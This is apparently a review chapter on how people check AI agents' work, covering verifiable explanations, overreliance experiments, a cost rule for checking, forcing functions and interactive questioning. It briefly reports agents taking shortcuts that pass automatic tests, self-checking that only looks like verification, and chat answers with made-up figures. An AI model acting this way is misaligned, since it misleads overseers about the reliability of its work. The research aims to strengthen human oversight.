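A faithful explanation can accompany a bad action, the reverse of the student filter case. *CURA* describes an agent that carried out its plan for editing a document exactly as written, but the plan contained wrong assumptions about the required style, and the result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. The same agent scored 0.99 when the researchers gave it the right content. Nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs, so an alarm that looks for signs of trouble would not have gone off. A faithful explanation of the bad run would have stated the style assumptions, and a user who knew the required style could have corrected them.

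## The effort of checking and the confidence it produces

Comparing that agent's assumptions with the required style would have taken effort, and people use agents largely to save effort. So the amount of work a check takes matters, as well as whether the explanation makes the check possible.

### Explanations that let the user verify an answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that when a program recommends an answer and a person decides, an explanation helps to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They count an explanation as helping only if the person and the program together do better than either would alone, which they call complementary performance.

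Suppose a program says that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, the user has to trust the program or solve the maze. If the program also draws its path, the user can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Finding the path may have meant searching many dead ends, but checking it takes only as long as following it. The check can confirm the program's answer but cannot refute it, because the maze may have another way through even if the drawn path crosses a wall.

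Now suppose the maze has three exits and the program must find the nearest one. It picks an exit and draws the path to it. The user can confirm that the path is valid, but not that the other two exits are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help, but that showing the shortest path to each of the three exits would. They did not test the prediction, and even with three paths the user would have to trust that each was the shortest to its exit.

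Many per-step explanations resemble the single path, including the spreadsheet note about missing values, which mentions no alternatives.

Two explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let a user check the answer. If a program answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the user can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. If it labels a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the user can't confirm the label from the highlight, even if the program relied on exactly that passage, because the reviewer may call the film terrible at the end. For a single decision, Fok and Weld therefore consider it largely irrelevant whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows what the program relied on. An unfaithful justification is useful if it helps the user check the answer, which a list of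 a large model's numerical weights doesn't do even though it is faithful.

A verifiable explanation can make even a poor program useful. Fok and Weld imagine one that labels images correctly 10% of the time, and a person who manages 80% alone. If the explanations always let the person recognise a right answer, the person accepts those and labels the rest unaided:

accuracy = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82.

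Fok and Weld also sorted 29 earlier comparisons by whether the explanation allowed verification. The five where it did all showed complementary performance. Of the 24 where it did not, 21 showed no complementary performance, and in the other three, people did as well with just the recommendation and a confidence score. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations, so this pattern is more an illustration of their theory than a test of it.

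### Making errors easier to see

One of those five comparisons comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which treats overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer. The paper argues that explanations had seemed useless in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, a list of ingredients saves little effort for someone guessing the calories in a photographed meal if they must also guess the calories in each ingredient.

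The researchers tested this with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to people's own accuracy. In some conditions it also showed its path, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze (10, 25 or 50 squares across) | A highlighted path reduced it only in the largest mazes |
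| Path highlighted, or written out as "left, up, right" | Highlighting reduced it; written directions did no better than no explanation |
| How obvious the error was | It fell to 0% when the path changed colour after crossing a wall |
| Bonus for each correct answer (1 cent or 50 cents) | The larger bonus reduced it |

A fifth experiment found that people valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder. Highlighting did not help in the medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted that it would help there too.

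The 0% comes from an exploratory test in which 15 people each saw three wrong suggestions. It shows that people reject an answer when they can plainly see it is wrong, but the display depended on software that detected where the path broke the rules. If an agent's software could detect errors that reliably, the agent could correct them before the user saw them.

Andreas Butz and colleagues at LMU Munich found what looks like the opposite in an online experiment with 200 people. Explanations that showed the features behind a prediction reduced overreliance for easy decisions, but the effect vanished as the decisions got harder. The results are compatible if an explanation's benefit depends on how much easier checking is than solving. A larger maze is much harder to solve, but a highlighted path through it remains easy to follow. A list of features doesn't make checking easier in this way,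 because a person who can't make the decision may not know what the features imply either.

Fok and Weld thus agree with Vasconcelos and colleagues that an explanation helps by making verification easier. Fok and Weld draw on the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that a user may skip even an easy check if a mistake would have almost no consequences for them.

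### When a check is worth making

A simple rule puts these considerations together. Check a step when

p × L × d > c,

where p is the chance that the step is wrong, L is the loss if the user misses the error, d is the chance that the check exposes an error if there is one, and c is the cost of checking. This is a simplification. It treats the steps separately, puts every loss in the same unit, ignores false alarms and assumes that the user can estimate the numbers.

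Take a 12-step run with nine routine steps and three that involve a real choice, such as what to put in blank cells. Suppose a routine step has a 2% chance of being wrong and an error in it costs 30 minutes, while a choice has a 10% chance of being wrong and an error costs 60 minutes. Each check takes 2 minutes. If the explanations are specific enough for a check to expose 80% of errors, the expected savings are

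routine step: 0.02 × 30 × 0.8 = 0.48 minutes,

choice: 0.10 × 60 × 0.8 = 4.8 minutes.

Only the three choices, not the routine steps, are worth the 2 minutes each check takes. If the explanations are so vague that a check exposes only 20% of errors, checking a choice saves just 0.10 × 60 × 0.2 = 1.2 minutes on average, which is less than the check takes, so no step is worth checking.

| What the user does | Minutes spent checking | Expected minutes lost to missed errors | Total |
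|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 0 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Checks the three choices, specific explanations | 6 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| Checks all 12 steps, specific explanations | 24 | 4.7 | 28.7 |
| Checks the three choices, vague explanations | 6 | 19.8 | 25.8 |

Even with good explanations, checking every step leaves a user worse off than checking none. When explanations are vague, a sensible user checks nothing, even though about 39% of those runs contain at least one error.

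The example also assumes that the user knows which steps involve a choice, but a vague explanation can hide that too. "Filled missing values" sounds routine, so the user may estimate the chance of an error at 2% instead of 10%. Even a check certain to expose the error would then seem to save only 0.02 × 60 × 1 = 1.2 minutes, and the user would skip it.

Accepting wrong work is therefore not always bad judgement. Fok and Weld distinguish judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by the strategy behind it. If a program is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, an unsure person should rely on the program, even in the rare case where it turns out to be wrong. Overreliance rates count outcomes, so they include some cases where not checking was reasonable.

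### How practitioners ration their attention

People who work with agents report adjusting their checking in roughly this way. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. About 70% of the survey respondents said that the importance or risk of the work affects how closely they oversee an agent, and 32% said that the agent's past reliability does. These two factors correspond to L and p in the rule.

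Users also limit the effort they spend on checking. While 67% said they check the reasoning, logs or record of actions, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skip reviewing the reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee with three hours to deliver described the attitude as "I'm not going to read anything". Another said that following the reasoning too closely turned them into "more of a maintainer of AI".

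Users who skip the reasoning may still be careful. About 74% said they review the agent's changes, which are better evidence of what it did than its stated reasons are. But some of the reported behaviour has little to do with weighing risks. A third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and interviewees described clicking through familiar prompts without looking closely. All these figures are self-reported, and people may be reluctant to admit how little they check.

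### Checks that could not find the error

The hardest number to estimate in the rule is d, the chance that a check would expose an error. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants did 71 tasks in which the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests missed, and they fixed the defect in 28 (39%).

In one such task, the agent had to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

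The researchers traced how far participants got in each task:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Task with a hidden defect | 71 |
| Participant did more than run the required tests | 65 |
| Participant checked a specific risk in the task's requirements | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Almost all participants did some checking, but they missed the most defects when their checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for.

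Checks aimed at a specific risk led to a fix in 26 of 40 tasks (d ≈ 0.65), while at most one generic check did. Either kind can feel like a proper check to the person doing it. For 34 of the 43 missed defects with valid confidence ratings (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was less than 0.3 points higher for defects they fixed than for those they missed. In the Magentic-UI study, people who used the checklist were also about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

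Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people each fixed one hidden defect and missed another, and rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on average for the one they fixed. They may have been better at noticing that they had checked less than usual than at judging whether the result was correct.

Time on task averaged 10.8 minutes when participants caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Participants probably spent part of the extra time repairing the code, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of checking would have found the missed defects.

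Some participants handed the checking to the agent. One asked it to handle edge cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them. Dissanayake and colleagues warn that asking the same agent to "check the code" can look like verification without adding an independent judgement. They consider tests written by the agent useful if the user understands what the tests cover and what they leave out. They did not compare the results of participants who asked the agent with those of participants who didn't, so the study does not show whether asking helped. One participant found a failure that the agent's tests might have missed, after noticing that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters and trying it.

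In the first three tasks, participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects. The researchers then showed them which of their solutions had been correct, and they fixed 18 of 35 in the tasks that followed. They checked no more often than before, but their checks produced evidence of the defect in 57% of tasks instead of 42%, and they recognised it more often. Their confidence hardly changed. Every participant got this feedback, so practice alone might explain the improvement.

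The experiment used short tasks with planted defects, and the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% for one task to 75% for another. The overall figure of 39% is therefore a poor guide to how often programmers miss defects in real work. The problem of checking the wrong thing is likely to be more general, since a user can run any number of tests without considering refunds.

### Making people think before they accept

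One possible remedy is to interrupt people before they can accept an answer. Designers call these interruptions cognitive forcing functions. For instance, a program may make users commit to their own answer before it shows its recommendation, or make them wait for the explanation.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that forcing functions reduced overreliance more than showing explanations alone did. But according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants also accepted fewer correct recommendations, and they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit went mainly to people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking.

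Later tests have had mixed results. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025), 264 people looked for shortest paths in networks and 210 people corrected short texts. They were given full, partial or no explanations. Partial explanations, which leave some of the thinking to the user, reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews this literature and reports that partial solutions worked better than no explanation but less well than complete ones. It also describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing interventions did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

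*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to agents. In it, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o produced for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging a draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would change if a key step were different, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

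According to the abstract, asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. The group asked about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the difference was statistically clear only when compared with the "what if" group, not with the people who answered no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful.

A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite result. People who had answered the questions about assumptions had less than half the odds of judging a draft accurately compared with people who had answered none. Contrary to the raw figures, the ranking of all four groups is reversed, and flawed drafts are easier to judge than sound ones. The researchers may have coded accuracy backwards in this analysis, in which case it would support the abstract. The paper does not mention the conflict, and the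 result is best treated as unsettled for now.

Forcing functions can get a user to check an explanation, but they don't give the user anything to check it against. Someone who has to look at the spreadsheet note for another 30 seconds still won't learn what value the agent used. A question about assumptions is more promising because it directs the user's attention to something they may know to be false.

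### When a human reviewer makes results worse

Reviewing takes time, and a reviewer can also overrule correct work. In the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with an AI did better than people alone (effect size g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision.

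The result depended on which of the two was better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

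Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

A larger analysis by the same three researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and used AI agents to search for papers and extract data. It confirms that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

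That association is exploratory, and it may not mean that people checked better. If the AI is better at the task than the person, an explanation that just persuades the person to follow the AI more often will also improve the results.

Users still have reason to review agents that outperform them, because an agent's task can depend on facts that only the user knows, such as where the family in the aquarium task lived. By contrast, most experiments in the first meta-analysis concerned a single decision, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and had an answer that was right for everyone.

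### Responsibility without the means to supervise

If checking takes a lot of effort and often fails, it is questionable whether users should be responsible for it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that companies and policymakers treat users as a safety mechanism without giving them the means to supervise agents. For example, when OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode, it told users that "you're always in control".

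Passi and Singh divide oversight into four components. Users need to know what the system can do and how it fails, observe what it is doing, control how it works, and intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Yet the makers of the agents Passi and Singh observed tend to concentrate on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

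A system of five cooperating agents illustrates the problem. It was asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, far longer than most people would spend on such a question. Yet because the log is available, the user may seem to have had a fair chance to check it.

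A user in this position risks becoming a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for failures that others helped cause, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Passi and Singh want to divide responsibility between the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. Builders would make outputs easier to trace to the actions behind them, and deployers would give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent. Their evidence comes mainly from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, so it shows how supervision can fail, but not how often users take the blame or whether these measures would help them find more errors.

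Passi and Singh want to keep the user involved, and their own fieldwork gives a good reason to. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result passed the automatic test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. If the agent had picked another fly, the same shortcut could have given a wrong result.

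Knowledge of the subject can also make a check very quick. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, because a walking fly moves them alternately, so the two lines should alternate too. Looking at the plot takes seconds, but a reader who did not know how flies walk would not have thought to do it. The check would still miss some errors, such as every label being shifted by one video frame, because the lines would still alternate.

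## Questioning the agent: methods and test results

A user who doesn't know what the plot of a walking fly should look like can still ask the agent about it. Interactive questioning lets the user ask about a particular step, so the agent doesn't have to guess in advance what the user will want to know. The quality of the answer depends on how the system produces it. Some systems rerun a calculation, while others only compose a likely sentence.

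### Three kinds of interactivity

Papers use the word "interactive" for at least three different activities. For the sales sheet with 40 blank cells, they would look like this:

| What the user does | In the sales sheet | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Moves through a fixed explanation | Opens the note and clicks through to the filled cells | Text and cells that were already there |
| Asks a question | "Why 50 and not zero?" | A new answer, true or false |
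| Tests a change | Enters zero in the blanks and recalculates | A new total, 3,000 instead of 5,000 |

Navigating a fixed explanation can make evidence easier to find, but it can't add a reason that the agent left out. Asking the agent a question may bring out that reason, or the agent may invent one. Changing a value the agent used shows how much the result depends on it, but not which value is right. Many systems combine these activities (Pista has clickable cells, an Ask button and branches), so a study showing that an "interactive" system helped may not show whether asking questions helped.

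### Replies taken from a program's own rules

MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on infections, reasoned with explicit if-then rules. A doctor could ask it "why" and "how", and it displayed the rules behind an inference.

Suppose a program of this type had filled in the sales sheet using the rule "if a cell is blank and its column holds numbers, enter the column's average." If the user asked how it had arrived at 50, it would display this rule and the facts that triggered it. The reply is faithful by design because the program displays the same rule it ran. A user who knows the shop's opening days could also see that the rule is missing a condition for days when the shop was closed.

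In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) point out that such explanations are harder to provide for current systems, which don't represent their knowledge as logical rules. A language model has no stored rule about blank cells to display.

### Making a planner follow the user's alternative

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal at a low cost. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, answer the question "why A rather than B?" by having the planner do B. Their method has four stages:

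1. The user asks a question about the plan.
2. The system turns the user's alternative into a formal constraint, φ.
3. It adds the constraint to the original planning problem Π, which gives a restricted problem, Π × φ.
4. The planner solves the restricted problem, and the user compares the two plans.

For example, a planner sends a driver along the motorway, which takes 42 minutes, and the driver asks why it didn't choose the coast road. The system plans again with the constraint that the route must use the coast road. The new route takes 47 minutes, so the comparison of travel times supports the original choice. If it had taken 40 minutes, the comparison would have exposed an error.

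A 40-minute route would be an error because every route that satisfies the constraint was also available without it. With T for the time of the fastest possible route,

T(Π × φ) ≥ T(Π).

If a planner finds a faster route after accepting a constraint, it therefore failed to find the fastest route the first time.

| Time of the forced alternative | What the driver learns about the 42-minute route |
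|---|---|
| 47 minutes | It is five minutes faster than the alternative the planner found |
| 42 minutes | Time doesn't explain why the planner chose it |
| 40 minutes | It was not the fastest route |
| No route found | The alternative may be impossible |

The 40-minute result is stronger evidence than the 47-minute one because, as Krarup and colleagues note, planners often return a valid plan rather than the best one. If this planner had failed to find a 41-minute route along the coast, its 47-minute result would wrongly support the motorway.

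The comparison also covers only what the planner measures. A driver who likes the view may accept five extra minutes, so the answer helps them decide even though the planner made no mistake. If the driver also wants to avoid tolls, they can add that as a second constraint and compare again. But the question has to use terms the planner can represent, so a planner with no measure of niceness can't answer "Why not a nicer road?"

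The paper's running example has two robots moving pallets between six shelves arranged in a ring. The user questions the step from shelf 4 to shelf 5 in a robot's trip from shelf 3 to shelf 6. The chosen route takes 5 + 1 + 3 = 9 units of time. If the robot may not go from shelf 4 to shelf 5, its only other route takes 8 + 4 + 4 = 16. A user who doubts the route can check both sums.

Krarup and colleagues studied what people ask about plans by showing 15 participants videos of three scenarios and collecting 168 questions. They counted 157 "why" questions and classified 151 of the 168 as contrastive. In the largest group, of 75 questions, participants asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out. A plain "why did it do that?" would also fit this group, so the figures don't show that most participants had a particular alternative in mind. The method can still answer such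 a question by forbidding the action and planning again.

A user could do something similar with an agent built on a language model. In the Detroit apartment search, for instance, they could have the agent search again without the student filter. If a cheaper apartment turned up, the filter had been hiding it. But this takes longer than reading an answer, and a language model may do other things differently the second time. Some steps, such as sending an email or paying a bill, can't be repeated just to see what happens.

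### Searching for clips of the agent's behaviour

ASQ-IT, a system built by Amitai and colleagues, answers users' questions about an agent with video clips. It works with agents that have learned by trial and error, such as a program that drives a car on a simulated four-lane highway. The system records many drives and labels each moment with simple facts, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". The user then chooses from menus how a clip should begin and end, and what should change or stay the same in between.

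The system translates these choices into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A user might want clips that begin in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 4, with the car no longer behind another at some point along the way. In symbols, this is

(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane-4,

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "at some point" and G means "from then on". To find a match, the software reads a recording forwards until a stretch that satisfies the formula has just ended, then reads backwards to find where that stretch began. The search itself took about a fifth of a second on average.

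The menus replaced free text because people in early trials wrote requests that were too vague to search for, such as "The Frog can jump longer" for an agent playing the video game *Frogger*. In a test, 38 people without special training answered six multiple-choice questions about queries and their meaning. On four of the questions, about 90% answered correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from misunderstanding the conditions on the middle of a clip.

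A clip is an accurate record of what the agent did, but it doesn't give a reason, so the user has to infer one from the pattern. The system also returns only clips that match the query. One participant asked for clips that ended in a particular lane, partly to see whether the car would fail to get there. The experimenter had to explain that the system would never return such a failure, because a drive that ended elsewhere would not match.

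### Answers that a language model writes in chat

Users can question an agent built on a language model in ordinary language, without menus. The model receives the question, the earlier conversation and whatever part of the trace is still available, and generates a reply. If the driver asks about the coast road, the agent might reply, "The coast road would take longer."

The agent can arrive at that answer in three ways. It may have looked up the coast road during the run, in which case the trace contains the evidence. It may look it up now, which makes the answer about as good as the planner's comparison. Or it may do neither, in which case the model has computed no travel time and has only produced the kind of sentence that usually follows such a question. The reply reads the same in all three cases, and a specific figure such as "47 minutes" would sound better supported even if the model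 had made it up.

A model in a chat window can still make a proper comparison by running a route planner and reporting the result. The driver needs to see that it ran the planner, or check a map.

### Finding a planted fault

Amitai and colleagues compared ASQ-IT with a static summary in a debugging task. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning had to find out what made a simulated car start trying to hit other cars. The researchers had planted this fault, which appeared once the car had been in lane 2 and above another car on the screen.

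All participants first watched two videos of the faulty car and suggested causes. Eight then tested their ideas with ASQ-IT. The other five used HIGHLIGHTS, which offered 40 clips that an algorithm had selected for importance and variety. A participant got three points for the exact cause, one for a partly correct answer and none for an unrelated one. In the first round, someone who listed the exact cause among several suggestions got two points.

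| Measure | ASQ-IT (8 people) | Static summary (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before using the system | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.40 |
| Exact cause as final answer | 4 people | 1 person |
| Average number of clips watched | 30 | 47 |

The averages moved in the direction the researchers hoped for, but the final difference of 0.48 points has a standard error of about 0.6, so it could easily be due to chance. The scoring also explains part of the static group's fall, because people who had earned two points for a list had to commit to a single answer at the end.

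How people searched is more informative than the scores. One ASQ-IT user suspected that the cause was being in lane 2 and above another car at the same time. They requested clips with both conditions, then clips with the car above another in any lane, and also tested whether lane 2 alone was enough. Users of the static summary couldn't separate the two conditions unless it happened to include the right clip. Three of the five had the correct cause at some point but dropped it for a more general answer. One said that even 100 videos "wouldn't help me because I need to refute".

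These were favourable conditions for asking questions. The participants knew there was a fault, had some technical training and could get help with the system from the experimenter, who sat with both groups. Most people who review an agent's work don't know whether there is a fault to find.

### Talking about an explanation instead of rereading it

*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested questions in ordinary language with 60 people who had not done research on explaining AI. The participants saw explanations of three programs that recognised objects in photographs. Each explanation marked the parts of the image that had most influenced a program's answer. All three programs gave the same answers, so participants had to use the explanations to pick the program that would be most accurate on new photographs.

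The researchers then divided the participants into three groups of 20. One group discussed an explanation with EMCEE, a chatbot they had trained for this purpose. The second discussed it with LLaVA-1.5, the general model from which they had built EMCEE. The third reread the material for 15 minutes, about the average length of a conversation. Afterwards, everyone repeated the selection task. The table averages the paper's results for four methods of marking the images.

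| Group | Right choices before | Right choices after | Own rating of understanding, before and after (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the explanation | 45% | 47% | 4.15, 4.10 |
| Chatted with LLaVA-1.5 | 46% | 54% | 3.90, 4.70 |
| Chatted with EMCEE | 46% | 67% | 3.90, 5.20 |

Guessing would give 33%. The groups improved by significantly different amounts (p = 0.007). This is the best evidence from these experiments that a conversation can help people do something with an explanation that they couldn't do by reading it.

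It is less clear whether asking questions caused the improvement. The chatbots gave people new information about how the explanations worked, while the third group had only the original text. A group that read a transcript of another person's conversation would have helped separate the effect of asking from the effect of the new information. If that group had improved just as much, a better static text would have been enough.

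The researchers also chose photographs for which the most accurate program had the most reasonable explanation. This made the task a fair test of whether people understood the explanations, but an agent's explanation often contains no sign that the work is wrong. Participants also chose between programs rather than deciding whether a particular answer was correct.

Some of the chatbots' answers were false. Three annotators rated a sample of 30 answers from each chatbot, and on average judged 83% of EMCEE's and 72% of LLaVA-1.5's to be factually correct. People who talked to LLaVA-1.5 nonetheless rated their own understanding 0.8 points higher afterwards. Current models would probably make fewer errors, since LLaVA-1.5 is old and small by today's standards.

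### When a conversation makes bad advice more persuasive

An experiment on loan decisions had a much less encouraging result. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. XAI stands for explainable AI. Each of the ten cases listed 11 facts, such as the applicant's income and the size of the loan. Participants first decided alone, then saw a program's advice, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their decision.

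One group got only the advice. The others could also explore five kinds of explanation, including which facts had mattered most, the smallest change that would reverse the advice, and what the program would advise for an altered application. The groups differed in how they got these explanations:

- A dashboard let participants switch between the explanations.
- A scripted chat offered questions as buttons and menus.
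- An "evaluative" version of the scripted chat also compared the explanations with the facts that the participant had considered most important.
- A chat with agents built on GPT-4 accepted any typed question, ran the matching explanation method and put the result into words.

The main measure of overreliance is how often participants who were right at first kept their answer after receiving wrong advice.

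| Group | Kept their own right answer | Final accuracy | Average time in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Evaluative chat | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chat | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

All four groups with explanations abandoned correct answers significantly more often than the group with only the advice, and the GPT-4 group also did so significantly more often than the dashboard group. Only three of the ten pieces of advice were wrong, so each person's score depends on few cases.

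Accuracy hardly shows the problem, and the differences in it were not statistically significant. The share of errors found (E) and the share of correct advice accepted (A) are more revealing. The paper doesn't report them, but they follow from the accuracy and from the share of decisions that agreed with the advice. With seven of ten pieces of advice correct,

accuracy = 0.7A + 0.3E,

agreement = 0.7A + 0.3(1 − E).

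Subtracting the first from the second and solving for E gives

E = ½ × [1 − (agreement − accuracy) / 0.3].

In the GPT-4 group, agreement was 0.89 and accuracy was 0.63, so E is about 0.07. The results for all five groups are below. Rounding in the paper could shift the share of errors found by up to two percentage points.

| Group | Agreement with the advice | Errors found | Correct advice accepted |
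|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 30% | 76% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 15% | 86% |
| Scripted chat | 89% | 13% | 90% |
| Evaluative chat | 85% | 15% | 85% |
| GPT-4 chat | 89% | 7% | 87% |

Explanations made people accept more of both the correct and the wrong advice. The gains and losses roughly offset each other, so accuracy stayed nearly the same. People who talked to GPT-4 accepted 93% of the wrong advice and a slightly smaller share of the correct advice. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 70%, higher than any group's average.

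The answers in the GPT-4 chat were based on real calculations, because the agents ran the same explanation methods as the dashboard. But the calculations showed how the program had arrived at its advice, and a program can arrive at wrong advice from facts that seem sensible. A user who learns that income was the most important factor still can't tell from that whether this applicant will repay. In the driver's case, comparing travel times with the second route can expose an error because it tests the choice itself.

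He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believed they understood the program better than they did. Consistent with this, the GPT-4 group had the longest sessions but was significantly worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the facts that most influenced the program. According to the abstract, conversation improved understanding compared with the dashboard, but the paper's own test found no significant difference.

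The GPT-4 result warrants caution because the researchers added that group after registering their study plan, and the model is now several generations old. All participants with a chat also had to view at least two kinds of explanation before continuing, so the study doesn't show what happens when people ask questions only when they have doubts. A newer model would explain the program more fluently, which could increase overreliance as easily as reduce it.

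### Better displays without any questions

A study that didn't involve questioning also found clear improvements. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had 125 undergraduates check ten solutions to school mathematics problems. Nine contained a deliberately inserted error, and participants had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

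Each participant used one of four displays. One was ordinary text. The other three presented the solution in different forms, one as separate steps of text, one as lines of simplified computer code and one as a graph. All three had a summary of the problem beside the solution, a different colour for each quantity and buttons for moving through the solution.

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
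|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Separate steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive displays did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The differences in time between individual displays were not significant.

The abstract calls the first column an error detection rate, but it includes the one correct solution. Someone who rejected all ten solutions without reading them would have scored 90%, more than the average for any display. The second column is better evidence, because rejecting every solution doesn't identify the wrong step. The paper also gives exactly the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for judging solutions, finding the wrong step and response time, which is almost certainly a mistake.

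Participants in this study couldn't ask questions or change a number to see what would happen. The buttons moved them through a finished text, and the colours and summary may have helped as much as the buttons did. The study is good evidence that clear layout helps when an explanation contains everything needed to find the error, as a worked calculation does. It can't show whether questioning an agent would reveal why it entered 50 in a blank cell.

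### The experiment that is still missing

No experiment from 2026 seems to isolate the effect of questioning a language-model agent. Such an experiment would give all participants the same finished work and trace, let only some of them question the agent about the work, and count the errors each group found. Several recent studies use parts of this design.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) compared two ways of questioning a planner. Of the 131 participants, 65 used fixed templates and 66 used a language model. The study had no group without explanations, because every participant could ask questions and the researchers kept only people who had used the explanations at least once.

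In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants guessed how a model would answer a follow-up question, first without and then with an explanation of its reasoning. The researchers supplied the question, so participants didn't have to think of one. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), people corrected steps in a model's answer and the model then rewrote the later steps, which let people test the effect of a change.

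The comparison of Pista with a plain agent doesn't isolate the effect of the Ask button either, because the two differed in many other ways.

### Users may not know what to ask

A chat window helps only if the user thinks of a useful question. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Atlas* that follow-up questions work for people who already know what they want to find out, but that reviewing a long run also involves discovering what deserves attention.

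In one example, a researcher leaves an agent to investigate a question overnight. By morning it has processed more than 120 papers, run 46 experiments and written 166 reports. It has also narrowed six families of models to two and adopted a scoring rule that throws out partly correct answers. The researcher could ask about the scoring rule and might get a good answer, but they would first have to suspect that there was something to ask about.

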